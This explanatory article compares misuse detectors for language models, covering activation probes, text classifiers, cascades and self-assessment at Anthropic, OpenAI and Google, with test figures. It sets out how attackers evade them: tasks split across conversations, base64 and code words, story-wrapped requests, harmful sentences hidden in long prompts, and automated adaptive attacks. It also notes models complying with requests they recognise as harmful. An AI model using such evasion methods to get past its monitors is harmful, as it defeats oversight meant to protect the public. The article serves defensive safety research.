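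Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can trick a model into writing something harmful more easily than they can control its internal activations. In the 2025 study, its researchers had warned that probes might be easier to fool. The bounty program can't show which view is right, because the red-teamers attacked the whole system rather than the probe alone.

The absence of a universal jailbreak in a bounty program is also limited evidence of robustness. Nobody in the program found one for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Automated attacks have since become much stronger. In an October 2026 update on its security goals, Anthropic described a system that searches for jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of production classifiers,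 the system beat the best human bounty submission in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programs had run for weeks or months.

A screening system can fail even when its classifier is accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. Anthropic also left its biological weapons classifiers off for 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They were off from May 2025 to April 2026, a period that overlapped with the month when Anthropic measured the new system on live traffic.

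### Probes on newer Claude models

Anthropic has since applied the same design to cyber-attacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a trained text classifier that examines whatever the probe flags. Their combined results determine whether to block the conversation. Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model released in September, has the same two stages.

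The first-stage probe on Fable 5.1 may be closer to a subject detector than its predecessor was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the probe escalates traffic it flags as "cyber related". Constitutional Classifiers++ was meant to detect jailbreak attempts from the first stage on, and its developers contrasted this with OpenAI's use of a topic filter. However, the Opus 5 card refers only to flagged traffic, so the wording may not reflect a real change. Anthropic trained both models' classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges, supplemented with jailbreaks and attacks by automated red-teamers, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which Claude works as an agent.

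Anthropic also uses linear probes to find examples for testing. To measure how often Fable 5.1's safeguards block searches for software vulnerabilities, it sampled relevant traffic picked out by its monitoring probes and had a language model grade the sample. Here the probes serve to detect subject matter rather than harm. On Claude Mythos Preview, which only vetted partners could use, probes monitored three categories of cyber use, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of that model's system card.

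Anthropic describes its current safeguards for biology in more general terms. The Opus 5 card lists "real-time classifier guards" against chemical and biological weapons. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same automated filters as Opus 5, while Claude Opus 5.5 has broader ones that also restrict some legitimate but risky biology research. These filters probably include probes, since Anthropic first built Constitutional Classifiers++ to guard against such weapons and then based its cyber safeguards on it.

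### Harmless requests that still trigger the safeguards

A detector can't always distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one from the text alone. In a post on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. The high-risk dual-use group includes breaking into a system to test its security. A criminal and a hired tester might write the same prompt, but only the tester has the system owner's permission. The conversation may not show whether the user has permission, so Anthropic blocks such requests by default and exempts some verified users on certain models.

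Anthropic also blocks many requests that it would prefer to allow, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. With Fable 5.1, a flagged request usually goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused. This makes a false positive less disruptive for the user, much as escalation does in the first stage of the cascade.

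Anthropic revised its biology safeguards because false positives were common. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an August update that, in testing, sent biology questions to a less capable model about 85% less often. Those who benefited included people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. The false positives resemble the probe's errors in the offline test, where it tended to flag harmless science, but they could have come from either stage.

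### Attacks split across conversations

Anthropic's newer tests give attackers more chances to learn from their failures. In one, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to a guarded model. It sees when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The tests cover the safeguards as a whole, so they do not give separate results for the probe.

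Outside testers also tried to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software vulnerabilities. Trajectory Labs, one of the testing companies, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the work into tasks that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works. They never revealed the target or the overall purpose to Fable 5.1.

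Four of those sessions led to a working attack, and in each one a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. In one of the four, the testers had Fable 5.1 write components in separate conversations. An exchange classifier can connect pieces scattered through one prompt, but not pieces in conversations it processes separately, and a probe on the model's activations has the same limit. Anthropic considers Fable 5.1's help in these sessions minor and expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without it.

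## Filters that read the text for nuclear and biological topics

A text classifier takes only text as input, so a company can run it on any model's traffic, or later on a user's whole history. A probe, by contrast, works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, and it scores one conversation at a time. OpenAI built its safeguard against biological weapons on text classifiers. The first detects whether the text is about biology, and a second model assesses whether it is harmful.

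### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguard as of July 2025, when OpenAI launched an agent that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it took precautions as if the agent could, and ran the safeguard on all the agent's traffic.

The first tier is a fast classifier that sends anything related to biology to the second tier, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before giving a verdict). The reasoning model compares the agent's response with a taxonomy of biological threats. The most serious category covers help with almost no legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. The high-risk dual-use category covers help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or spreading a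 self-replicating agent. This category includes some vaccine research. General scientific explanations count as low-risk. The category determines whether the user sees the response.

In each turn of a conversation, the two tiers run on the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer, so they can act at the prompt stage or later. If a prompt hides its subject, the filter may still recognize the subject when the agent searches for something or starts to answer.

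Many jailbreaks disguise the purpose of a request, for example by presenting it as research for a novel. This does little against a subject detector, because a novelist's question about growing anthrax is still about biology. To get past the first tier, an attacker has to hide the subject itself, in both the prompt and the answer.

### How much each tier catches

OpenAI reports each tier's precision and its recall, the share of relevant cases it catches.

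| Tier | What it has to recognize | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual-use content, among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two rows come from very different tests. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on prompts and answers that resembled its real traffic, with synthetic labels, and chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of the biology content. It tested the reasoning monitor on difficult cases labeled by biology experts, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline dual-use requests. The monitor would probably do better on ordinary biology questions.

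The topic classifier's modest precision adds little work for the second tier. For every 100 biology texts in the traffic, the classifier flags 96, plus about 34 texts on other subjects, so the second tier processes about 130 texts. OpenAI does not give biology's share of the traffic. If it were 5%, the second tier would process 6.5% of all traffic, and the topic classifier's false-positive rate would be about 1.8%.

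False positives matter more in the second tier because they block an answer. On the difficult test, more than a third of the responses the monitor flagged were acceptable. OpenAI chose high recall knowing that the filter would sometimes interfere with safe uses. It planned to give vetted customers a version that answers dual-use questions in detail and still blocks weaponization. By June 2026 it had a separate biology model for such users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the model is available only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

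If the two tiers' mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of the dangerous content. The agent's own training adds protection, and the agent responded safely to 87.9% of prompts in which experts had tried to extract forbidden biology. If the filter caught 80% of the remaining 12.1%, about 2.4% of such prompts would succeed. This estimate is rough because the numbers come from different test sets and a disguise that gets past the agent may well get past its monitors too.

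Red-teamers got past the safeguards during testing. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded its threshold for biological risk. Another 25 were complaints that the agent was too cautious with safe questions. For each of the 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had given the institute its policy text and the reasoning monitor's written reasoning, which ordinary attackers would not have. OpenAI then patched all seven jailbreaks. The published results don't distinguish between attacks that hid the subject from the first tier and attacks that caused errors in the second, so we can learn little from them about how robust topic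 detection is by itself.

### A nuclear classifier built without sharing secrets

The people who know best which nuclear questions are dangerous often can't tell a private company why, so Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons development from discussion of nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic.

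Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and announced it on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic compares the classifier to a spam filter but does not say what kind of model it uses. Unlike OpenAI's topic classifier, it has to distinguish harmful from harmless messages on the same subject, because it should not flag a student's question about reactors.

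Testing the classifier raised a second secrecy problem, because Anthropic also had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the agency, which checked them against the intended labels. Anthropic then refined its approach and repeated the process.

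In the published test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Because every error was a miss, these numbers also reveal the makeup of the test:

share of harmful prompts = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. The test therefore can't rule out a false-positive rate of 2% or 3%, which would matter a good deal when the content being detected is so rare. Refining the classifier over several rounds of similar prompts may also have made the result look better than it would on new prompts.

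When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A later step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic considers its performance on real traffic good but gives no error rates for it.

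A probe that reads activations could have made the same mistakes about the news if it had been trained on the same artificial prompts, because clear-cut examples of weapons work and nuclear medicine give a detector little information about how people discuss a war.

### General models against specialized filters

Several companies sell or give away ready-made filters for language models. Researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety center, built a benchmark called BELLS to test these filters and reported the results in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. The title refers to an argument in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialized ones.

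BELLS varies how harmful a request is separately from whether it comes with a jailbreak. It has 990 direct prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, in 11 categories such as fraud, hacking and weapons of mass destruction. More than 5,000 further prompts use three types of jailbreak. Some re-encode the request, for example in base64, some wrap it in a story, and some come from a program that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works.

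The overall score combines three rates and leaves out borderline prompts and benign ones with jailbreaks. If the last term counts the benign prompts that a filter correctly leaves alone, the formula is

score = 0.25 × (share of direct harmful prompts caught) + 0.25 × (share of harmful jailbreaks caught) + 0.5 × (1 − false-positive rate)

A filter that flags nothing would get 0.5, and so would one that flags everything, so only the range above 0.5 reflects any skill.

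In early 2025 the researchers tested five specialized filters, including Meta's Prompt Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo. General models such as Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, when asked to "Classify the following prompt as harmful or benign," scored higher than every specialized filter. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught no direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including weapons of mass destruction. LLM Guard did well against some elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the prompts in base64. Some filters reacted to the form of a jailbreak and ignored its content, so they flagged even a recipe for hot chocolate.

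This comparison is somewhat unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, whose developers designed them to detect jailbreaks and planted instructions. Their failure on plain questions reflects the use of the wrong tool more than a weakness of text classifiers in general. Llama Guard's result is stronger evidence because Meta did design it to detect harmful content. The researchers tested it only on direct prompts, and it did worse than every general model. The best specialized filter was NeMo, which works by querying a general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

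The general models also used far more computation, so the benchmark is evidence that any misuse detector needs a capable model. A company can fine-tune such a model to detect misuse, as Anthropic did for Constitutional Classifiers, but CeSIA had no access to classifiers like these. None of the systems it tested was consistently reliable, and each missed at least 20% of the harmful prompts in at least one category.

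Combining models seemed to help. On 100 prompts, a vote among GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.5 had a detection rate of 94%, compared with 90% for the best single model. But the sample was small, so the vote caught at most four more prompts, and it requires running all three models.

A general model asked for a verdict may not give one, whereas a probe always produces a score. The researchers had to leave out Meta's Llama models because these models gave no answer more than half of the time.

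Models also often answered prompts they had classified as harmful or refused ones they had classified as benign. This happened on about 30% of the prompts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half with Mistral Large and Grok 2. A model can therefore comply with a request it is able to recognize as harmful, which is a reason to use a monitor, whether a probe or a text classifier, in addition to refusals.

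### Letting the model judge its own conversation

A commenter on CeSIA's post objected that a company has to run its monitor on every query, and that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the computation. CeSIA replied that recent models are fairly cheap and that robustness should come first in critical applications.

The doubling occurs when the monitor reads the conversation from scratch. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids this. After Claude responds, the server still holds the intermediate results from processing the conversation. Anthropic then adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety, and Claude writes a brief assessment. The assessment states whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm and whether Claude refused, and gives a priority for human review and a one-sentence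 explanation. The only extra computation is for the instruction and the few tokens of the assessment.

The method is close to the suffix probe in the 2025 bioweapon study, except that Claude puts its verdict into words.

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These numbers measure agreement with another model, which also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

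Self-assessment comes too late to stop the first harmful answer in a conversation. It may also repeat the main model's mistakes. If an attacker has led Claude to treat a request as innocent, the assessment may classify it as innocent too.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI now also uses probes, but to monitor its own AI agents during training and testing, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Activation classifiers score every token the agent generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use much more computation and read the agent's actions and reasoning. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem.

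OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages of this system in order: activation probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI has since built a parallel system for customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools.

In this system, probes supplement models that read text. They don't replace the biology filter, because they monitor the agent for misconduct, while the filter checks what users ask and receive. The probes score tokens that the agent has already begun to produce, so they aren't early in time.

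OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. The probes probably account for little of that. The later stages run large models on long records of activity, so the added computation depends mostly on how much the probes escalate.

OpenAI could in principle replace the first tier of its biology filter with a probe too. If that tier uses about as much computation as the separate classifier that linear probes roughly matched in Anthropic's 2025 study, the saving would equal about 2% of the main model's computation. Recognizing biology is easier than recognizing bioweapon requests, so a topic filter could probably be smaller than that classifier, which would reduce the saving. The reasoning monitor would use as much computation as before unless the probe sent it fewer harmless texts.

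### What stored text makes possible

OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to question a model for weeks or months. A filter that misses the first dangerous conversation can therefore still be useful if OpenAI improves it and reruns it on the stored text. OpenAI could also check the stored text against a new rule, or search it for a pathogen that nobody had thought to look for.

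Activations are much harder to store than text. A vector of 5,120 numbers, at two bytes each, takes up about 10 kilobytes for every token at every layer, while the token itself is typically four or five characters. Storing a single layer would take about 2,000 times as much space as storing the text. A company could instead run the old conversations through the same version of the model again, but that would repeat the part of the work that takes the most compute. It could also keep the probe's scores, which take up hardly any space but only measure what the probe was trained to detect.

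A company that stores text can also have one classifier read several conversations together. Anthropic did something like this when it summarized flagged nuclear conversations together. This might catch an attacker who splits a forbidden task across conversations, as the testers did with Claude Fable 5.1, if the attacker uses one account or the company can link the attacker's accounts.

Some text filters are also easier to correct. Readers of a reasoning monitor's verdict can see which rule it applied and where it went wrong, and a model that works from written instructions can follow a new policy as soon as someone rewrites them. A probe, or a small text classifier like OpenAI's first tier, usually needs new examples and retraining. However, written reasons can help an attacker who sees them, as the UK AI Security Institute's access to OpenAI's monitor showed.

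### Text that only the main model understands

The main weakness of a separate filter is that it has to interpret the text on its own. A small topic classifier may be unable to decode base64 that a capable model can read, and scanning the output doesn't help if the attacker also asks for the answer in base64. Code words cause the same problem. In the attack that Cunningham and colleagues describe, "food flavorings" stands for dangerous reagents, so a topic classifier might classify the answer as a text about cooking. OpenAI's reasoning monitor would probably detect the substitution if it read the whole exchange, as Anthropic's exchange classifiers do, but it receives only what the first tier passes on.

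A probe may detect the hidden meaning of a coded term if it reads a layer where the main model has already decoded the term. Probes have this advantage mostly at deeper layers and on later tokens, because the model needs more processing to work out a code than to recognize a word.

Text monitors may also lose some of the evidence they now rely on. FAR.AI, a research organization that tested the ChatGPT agent for 40 hours, noted that the agent's safeguards depended heavily on monitoring its reasoning and tool use, which made this monitoring a possible single point of failure. FAR.AI still thought that reading the reasoning was more robust than reading only the final answer. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models scale. Better pretraining helps models solve problems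 without writing out the steps, and reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. A monitor that reads activations does not need the model to write its reasoning down, although a probe trained on one model still has to learn how the next model represents the same thing.

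## Detecting cyber-attack prompts sent to Gemini

A filter can pass every biology question to a second model without using much compute, because most conversations have nothing to do with biology. Cybersecurity is harder to separate out because people use language models heavily for programming, and ordinary programming questions can look a lot like questions about attacking software. A filter for all of cybersecurity would therefore pass on far more traffic.

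In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described training probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models at the time. The probes use only the prompt, so they can classify a request before Gemini responds. They read a single layer halfway through the model, and the researchers did not compare it with shallower layers.

### Defenders and attackers ask about the same things

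People who protect a hospital's network and people who want to attack it both need to know how attackers break in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that AI that finds and patches vulnerabilities faster could also help attackers exploit them. Google Cloud has described attackers who took advantage of this overlap by telling Gemini they were security researchers, or students in a hacking competition, to get information it would otherwise have withheld.

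A subject detector would flag both attackers and honest researchers, so the best test of the probe is how often it flags harmless questions about security.

In a side experiment, Kramár and colleagues also found that a simple linear probe recognizes a text's subject more accurately than it classifies ethical judgments. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognize news about politics, technology and entertainment. A linear probe that averages over the text had an AUROC of 0.97 on each subject, and the best of their more elaborate probes gained only 0.01 or 0.02. On four sets of ethical judgments, the same linear probe scored between 0.67 and 0.81, while their attention probe scored at least 0.94.

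Some of that gap comes from training the linear probe with a setup they had tuned for much larger probes. In earlier work, an ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on the ethical judgments. The linear probes in the cyber-attack study may have scored lower for the same reason.

### Finding one harmful sentence in a long prompt

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several large programs. An attacker can hide one harmful request in a lot of harmless code. If a probe averages over the whole prompt, that request has almost no effect on the result.

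An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens matter. In the version used here, a small neural network first turns each token's activation into a shorter vector, y. The probe then computes two numbers for the token, a value v·y, which measures how harmful it looks, and a weight exp(q·y), which measures how much it should count. Training determines both q and v. The score is the weighted average

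attention score = Σ exp(q·y) × (v·y) / Σ exp(q·y)

where the sums run over all the tokens in the prompt. The main probes have ten such pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their scores.

The weights help only up to a point, because a million harmless tokens with small weights can still outweigh a sentence with large ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a hard maximum, which they call MultiMax. Each head drops the weights and takes the highest value of any token:

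MultiMax score = max (v·y)

A single misleading token can trigger this probe, so they also tried a sliding window, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. McKenzie and colleagues had already tried windows with unweighted averages.

To see the difference, suppose a probe has one head and flags any prompt with a score above 0. Each harmless token has a value of −3 and a weight of 1. A harmful sentence has 20 tokens, each with a value of +3 and a weight of 400. The last column shows a harmless prompt that contains one stray token with a value of +3 and a weight of 1.

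| Method | Harmful sentence in 1,000 tokens | Harmful sentence in 900,000 tokens | Stray token in 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −2.88 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Attention | 2.35 | −2.95 | −3.00 |
| Hard maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Sliding window of 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | −2.40 |

Only the sliding window classifies all three prompts correctly. It would also fail on the last prompt if the stray token had a large weight, because that token would then dominate its window.

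The real probes behaved much as the example suggests. The attention probe missed 88% of attacks hidden in long prompts and flagged none of the ordinary long prompts. The three probes that used the hard maximum without a sliding window in training missed less than 1% of the attacks but flagged 8%, 44% and 82% of the ordinary prompts. Even very rare errors on single tokens can cause many false alarms when prompts are this long. If one harmless token in a million has a misleadingly high value, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

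The sliding-window probe missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary prompts. The moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 study missed fewer attacks but flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary prompts. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory, and working around this made training 22 times as expensive. A sliding-window probe gets most of the benefit while training on short prompts.

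None of these designs is slow to run. An attention probe does not have to go back over the prompt whenever a token arrives, because it can update its average:

new average = old average + β × (v·y − old average)

Here β is the new token's weight divided by the sum of all the weights so far, including its own. Each head only needs to store its current average and that sum. A sliding-window probe also stores the numbers for the last ten tokens.

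### The tests

The training set was small, with about 3,200 prompts. It included 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, but no long prompts or jailbreaks. The researchers then tested the probes on nine kinds of prompt that each differed in some way from the training data.

Four kinds were harmless:

- Ordinary short prompts were mostly real requests to Gemini with personal data removed. The training prompts came from one Google product, and the test used only coding requests from another.
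- Harmless security questions resembled attacks on the surface, like the one about the Equifax breach.
- Ordinary long prompts combined real coding requests with the code of related public projects. They averaged over 900,000 tokens.
- Harmless security conversations continued for several turns without ever becoming malicious.

The other five kinds were attacks:

- Short attacks were direct requests, such as how to carry out an SQL injection (an attack that slips commands into a website's database).
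- Long-prompt attacks put a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last project.
- Multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious over several turns.
- Known jailbreaks applied published tricks to the short attacks, such as adding a particular string of characters at the end.
- Automated red-teaming prompts were stories written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a harmful request as a natural part of each story.

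A story might make a request harmless instead of just disguising it. To rule this out, the researchers had a language model compare Gemini's answer to the story with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. They counted the story as a successful attack only if the first answer was at least as harmful as the second.

The researchers combined the nine error rates into one number, which they used to compare detectors and to set each probe's threshold:

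weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weight

The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. Ordinary prompts have the largest weight because they are so common in real traffic. The small weight on security questions means the researchers would accept some false alarms on prompts that look like attacks.

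### Where the probe did better and worse than Flash

Kramár and colleagues chose the sliding-window probe with ten heads for most of their experiments. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash given a written instruction to classify the prompt.

| Test | Type of error | Mean linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
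| Ordinary short prompts | False positives | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False positives | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts | False positives | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | False positives | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long-prompt attacks | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
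| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe detects more than the subject. It caught 91% of short attacks and flagged only 7% of the harmless security questions, while a pure subject detector would have flagged nearly all of both. Some of this difference could come from wording, since a request to carry out an attack and a request to explain a famous one use different verbs. The study did not include a word-counting classifier, which would have helped test this.

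The probe flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash did and caught the same share of short attacks. This comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on expert-labeled examples, while Flash was given only an instruction. The researchers tried eight other instructions, and none reduced both misses and false positives. Unlike Anthropic, which fine-tuned its text classifiers, they did not fine-tune Flash for the task.

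Some of the tests were also small. The published percentages imply that the probe flagged 7 of 61 harmless security conversations and Flash flagged 12, and that the probe missed 7 of 231 long-prompt attacks and Flash missed 14. These differences could easily be due to chance. The mean linear probe missed 229 of the 231 long-prompt attacks, which is too many to be chance. Better training would probably not have fixed this, because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal.

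The probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did. One reason may be that its training set contained so few of them. Another may be that the evidence is spread over several innocent-looking messages. A ten-token window can detect such an attack only if the model has already combined the evidence in the activations of those tokens.

Among disguised requests, the probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash (2% versus 9%) but more of the red-teaming stories (42% versus 21%). A likely explanation is that many known jailbreaks add text around a request but leave its wording intact, so a probe that scores short windows can still detect it. A story replaces the wording, so the detector has to infer the request. The mean probe missed 70% of the known jailbreaks, which fits this explanation because the added text dilutes an average.

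Kramár and colleagues also tested whether an automated attacker could learn from its failures. The attacker had ten attempts at each of 100 requests and was told after each attempt whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. This worked no better than ten independent attempts. Still, after the researchers optimized the attacker's instructions, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time. If every request were equally easy to disguise, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 1 − 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others. The researchers conclude that their methods do not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

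The selected probe's false-positive rate is also too high for blocking prompts automatically. If 100 of a million short prompts were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 and wrongly flag about 7,000 others, so only about one alarm in 80 would be real. With Flash, about one alarm in 34 would be real. The false-positive rates for ordinary traffic could be lower, because the test used only coding requests, which resemble attacks more than most conversations do.

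### Whether the best probe beats the language models

In the paper's main results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error (2.04%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) and the attention probe trained on long prompts (2.38%). The probe that the text describes as the best, which uses a sliding window in training and a hard maximum afterward, has an error of 2.50%. The probes beat only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three LLMs, which has an error of 3.71%. The text nevertheless states that the best probe "outperforms all LLMs", and the latest version of the paper still contains this contradiction.

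The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. In an earlier version of the weighting, misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the selected probe had a weighted error of 0.88%, better than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. But with its threshold reset to suit those weights, the probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 70% of the red-teaming stories. The researchers changed the weighting because the miss rates were so high.

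The published errors also don't quite match the stated weights. Giving each of the five miss rates in the table a weight of 5 produces a weighted error of 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. The published values match a weight of about 2 for each miss rate. Flash has a lower error than the selected probe with either weight, but the size of the difference means little outside this formula.

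Differences among the better probes are too small to rank them. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They estimated that if they repeated this process, the selected probe would beat the simpler designs more than 99% of the time, but would beat a probe designed by AlphaEvolve only 51% of the time.

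AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at a form of the hard maximum. The resulting probe had a weighted error of 2.53%. AlphaEvolve received feedback on some long prompts during its search, so the probe's results on long prompts are a weaker test of whether it generalizes.

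The probe's design affected accuracy much more than the random starting point did. In typical training runs, the weighted error ranged from 6.4% for the mean linear probe to about 2.5% for the best design. Picking the best of 100 runs typically lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points.

### A cascade with two thresholds

The selected probe and Flash have different strengths, so combining them might work better than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. Only prompts that score between the thresholds go to Flash, and the probe alone classifies the rest.

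The researchers set each threshold separately because the probe may be more reliable at one end of its range than at the other. The simplest method would have been to place the thresholds at equal distances on either side of the probe's normal threshold.

Their method starts by sending every prompt to Flash, the most expensive option, and then reassigns the prompts with the lowest and highest probe scores to the probe. Suppose that letting the probe clear the 100 lowest-scoring prompts would add one mistake, while letting it flag the 100 highest-scoring ones would add four. Both changes save 100 calls to Flash, so the operator should start with the one that adds fewer mistakes. Repeating this comparison gives the lowest error for each number of calls to Flash. Sometimes a change reduces the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

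For budgets between two settings, an operator could use one setting for some prompts and the other for the rest. If the choice is random, however, an attacker could resend the same prompt until it gets through. The setting with the lowest error does not require this mixing.

The best cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, according to the main results, although an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. Sending more prompts to Flash made the cascade less accurate. Pairing the probe with Pro or Flash-Lite also worked better than using either model alone. The probe worked better with Flash than with Pro at every cost, even though the researchers left out most of the cost of Pro's reasoning.

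Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The probe adds almost nothing to that cost, since it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. If the doubtful prompts were of average length, sending 8% of all prompts to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending every prompt, and sending 3% would cost about one-thirty-third as much. The reported one-fiftieth is lower than both and may refer to a setting that sends fewer prompts and still beats Flash. Alternatively, the doubtful prompts may have been mostly short, which would lower the cost because one prompt of 900,000 tokens costs as much to read as 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

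The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the ranges for most settings overlap. Most of the uncertainty comes from the probe, since another 100 training runs could have produced a noticeably better or worse probe. The researchers also read the cost curve off the test data, which could make the best setting look slightly better than it is, but they did not consider this a problem because they varied only one quantity. The evidence that the cascade lowers cost is much stronger than the evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than Flash.

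The probe has more authority in this design than in Anthropic's. In Constitutional Classifiers++, every suspicious exchange gets a second check, and the final score combines both detectors. In the Gemini cascade, Flash never processes the prompts that the probe scores highest, so it can't correct false positives among them. An operator could avoid this by sending those prompts to Flash too. This would probably add few calls to Flash, because few prompts in real traffic score that high.

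### What Google has deployed

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of probes for detecting cyber-attacks in public versions of Gemini. They don't describe the deployed probes in detail or give their error rates on live traffic, so the test results may not apply to them directly. The study covers only prompts. The researchers list probes on the model's answers and probes that read every layer, like Anthropic's, as future work.

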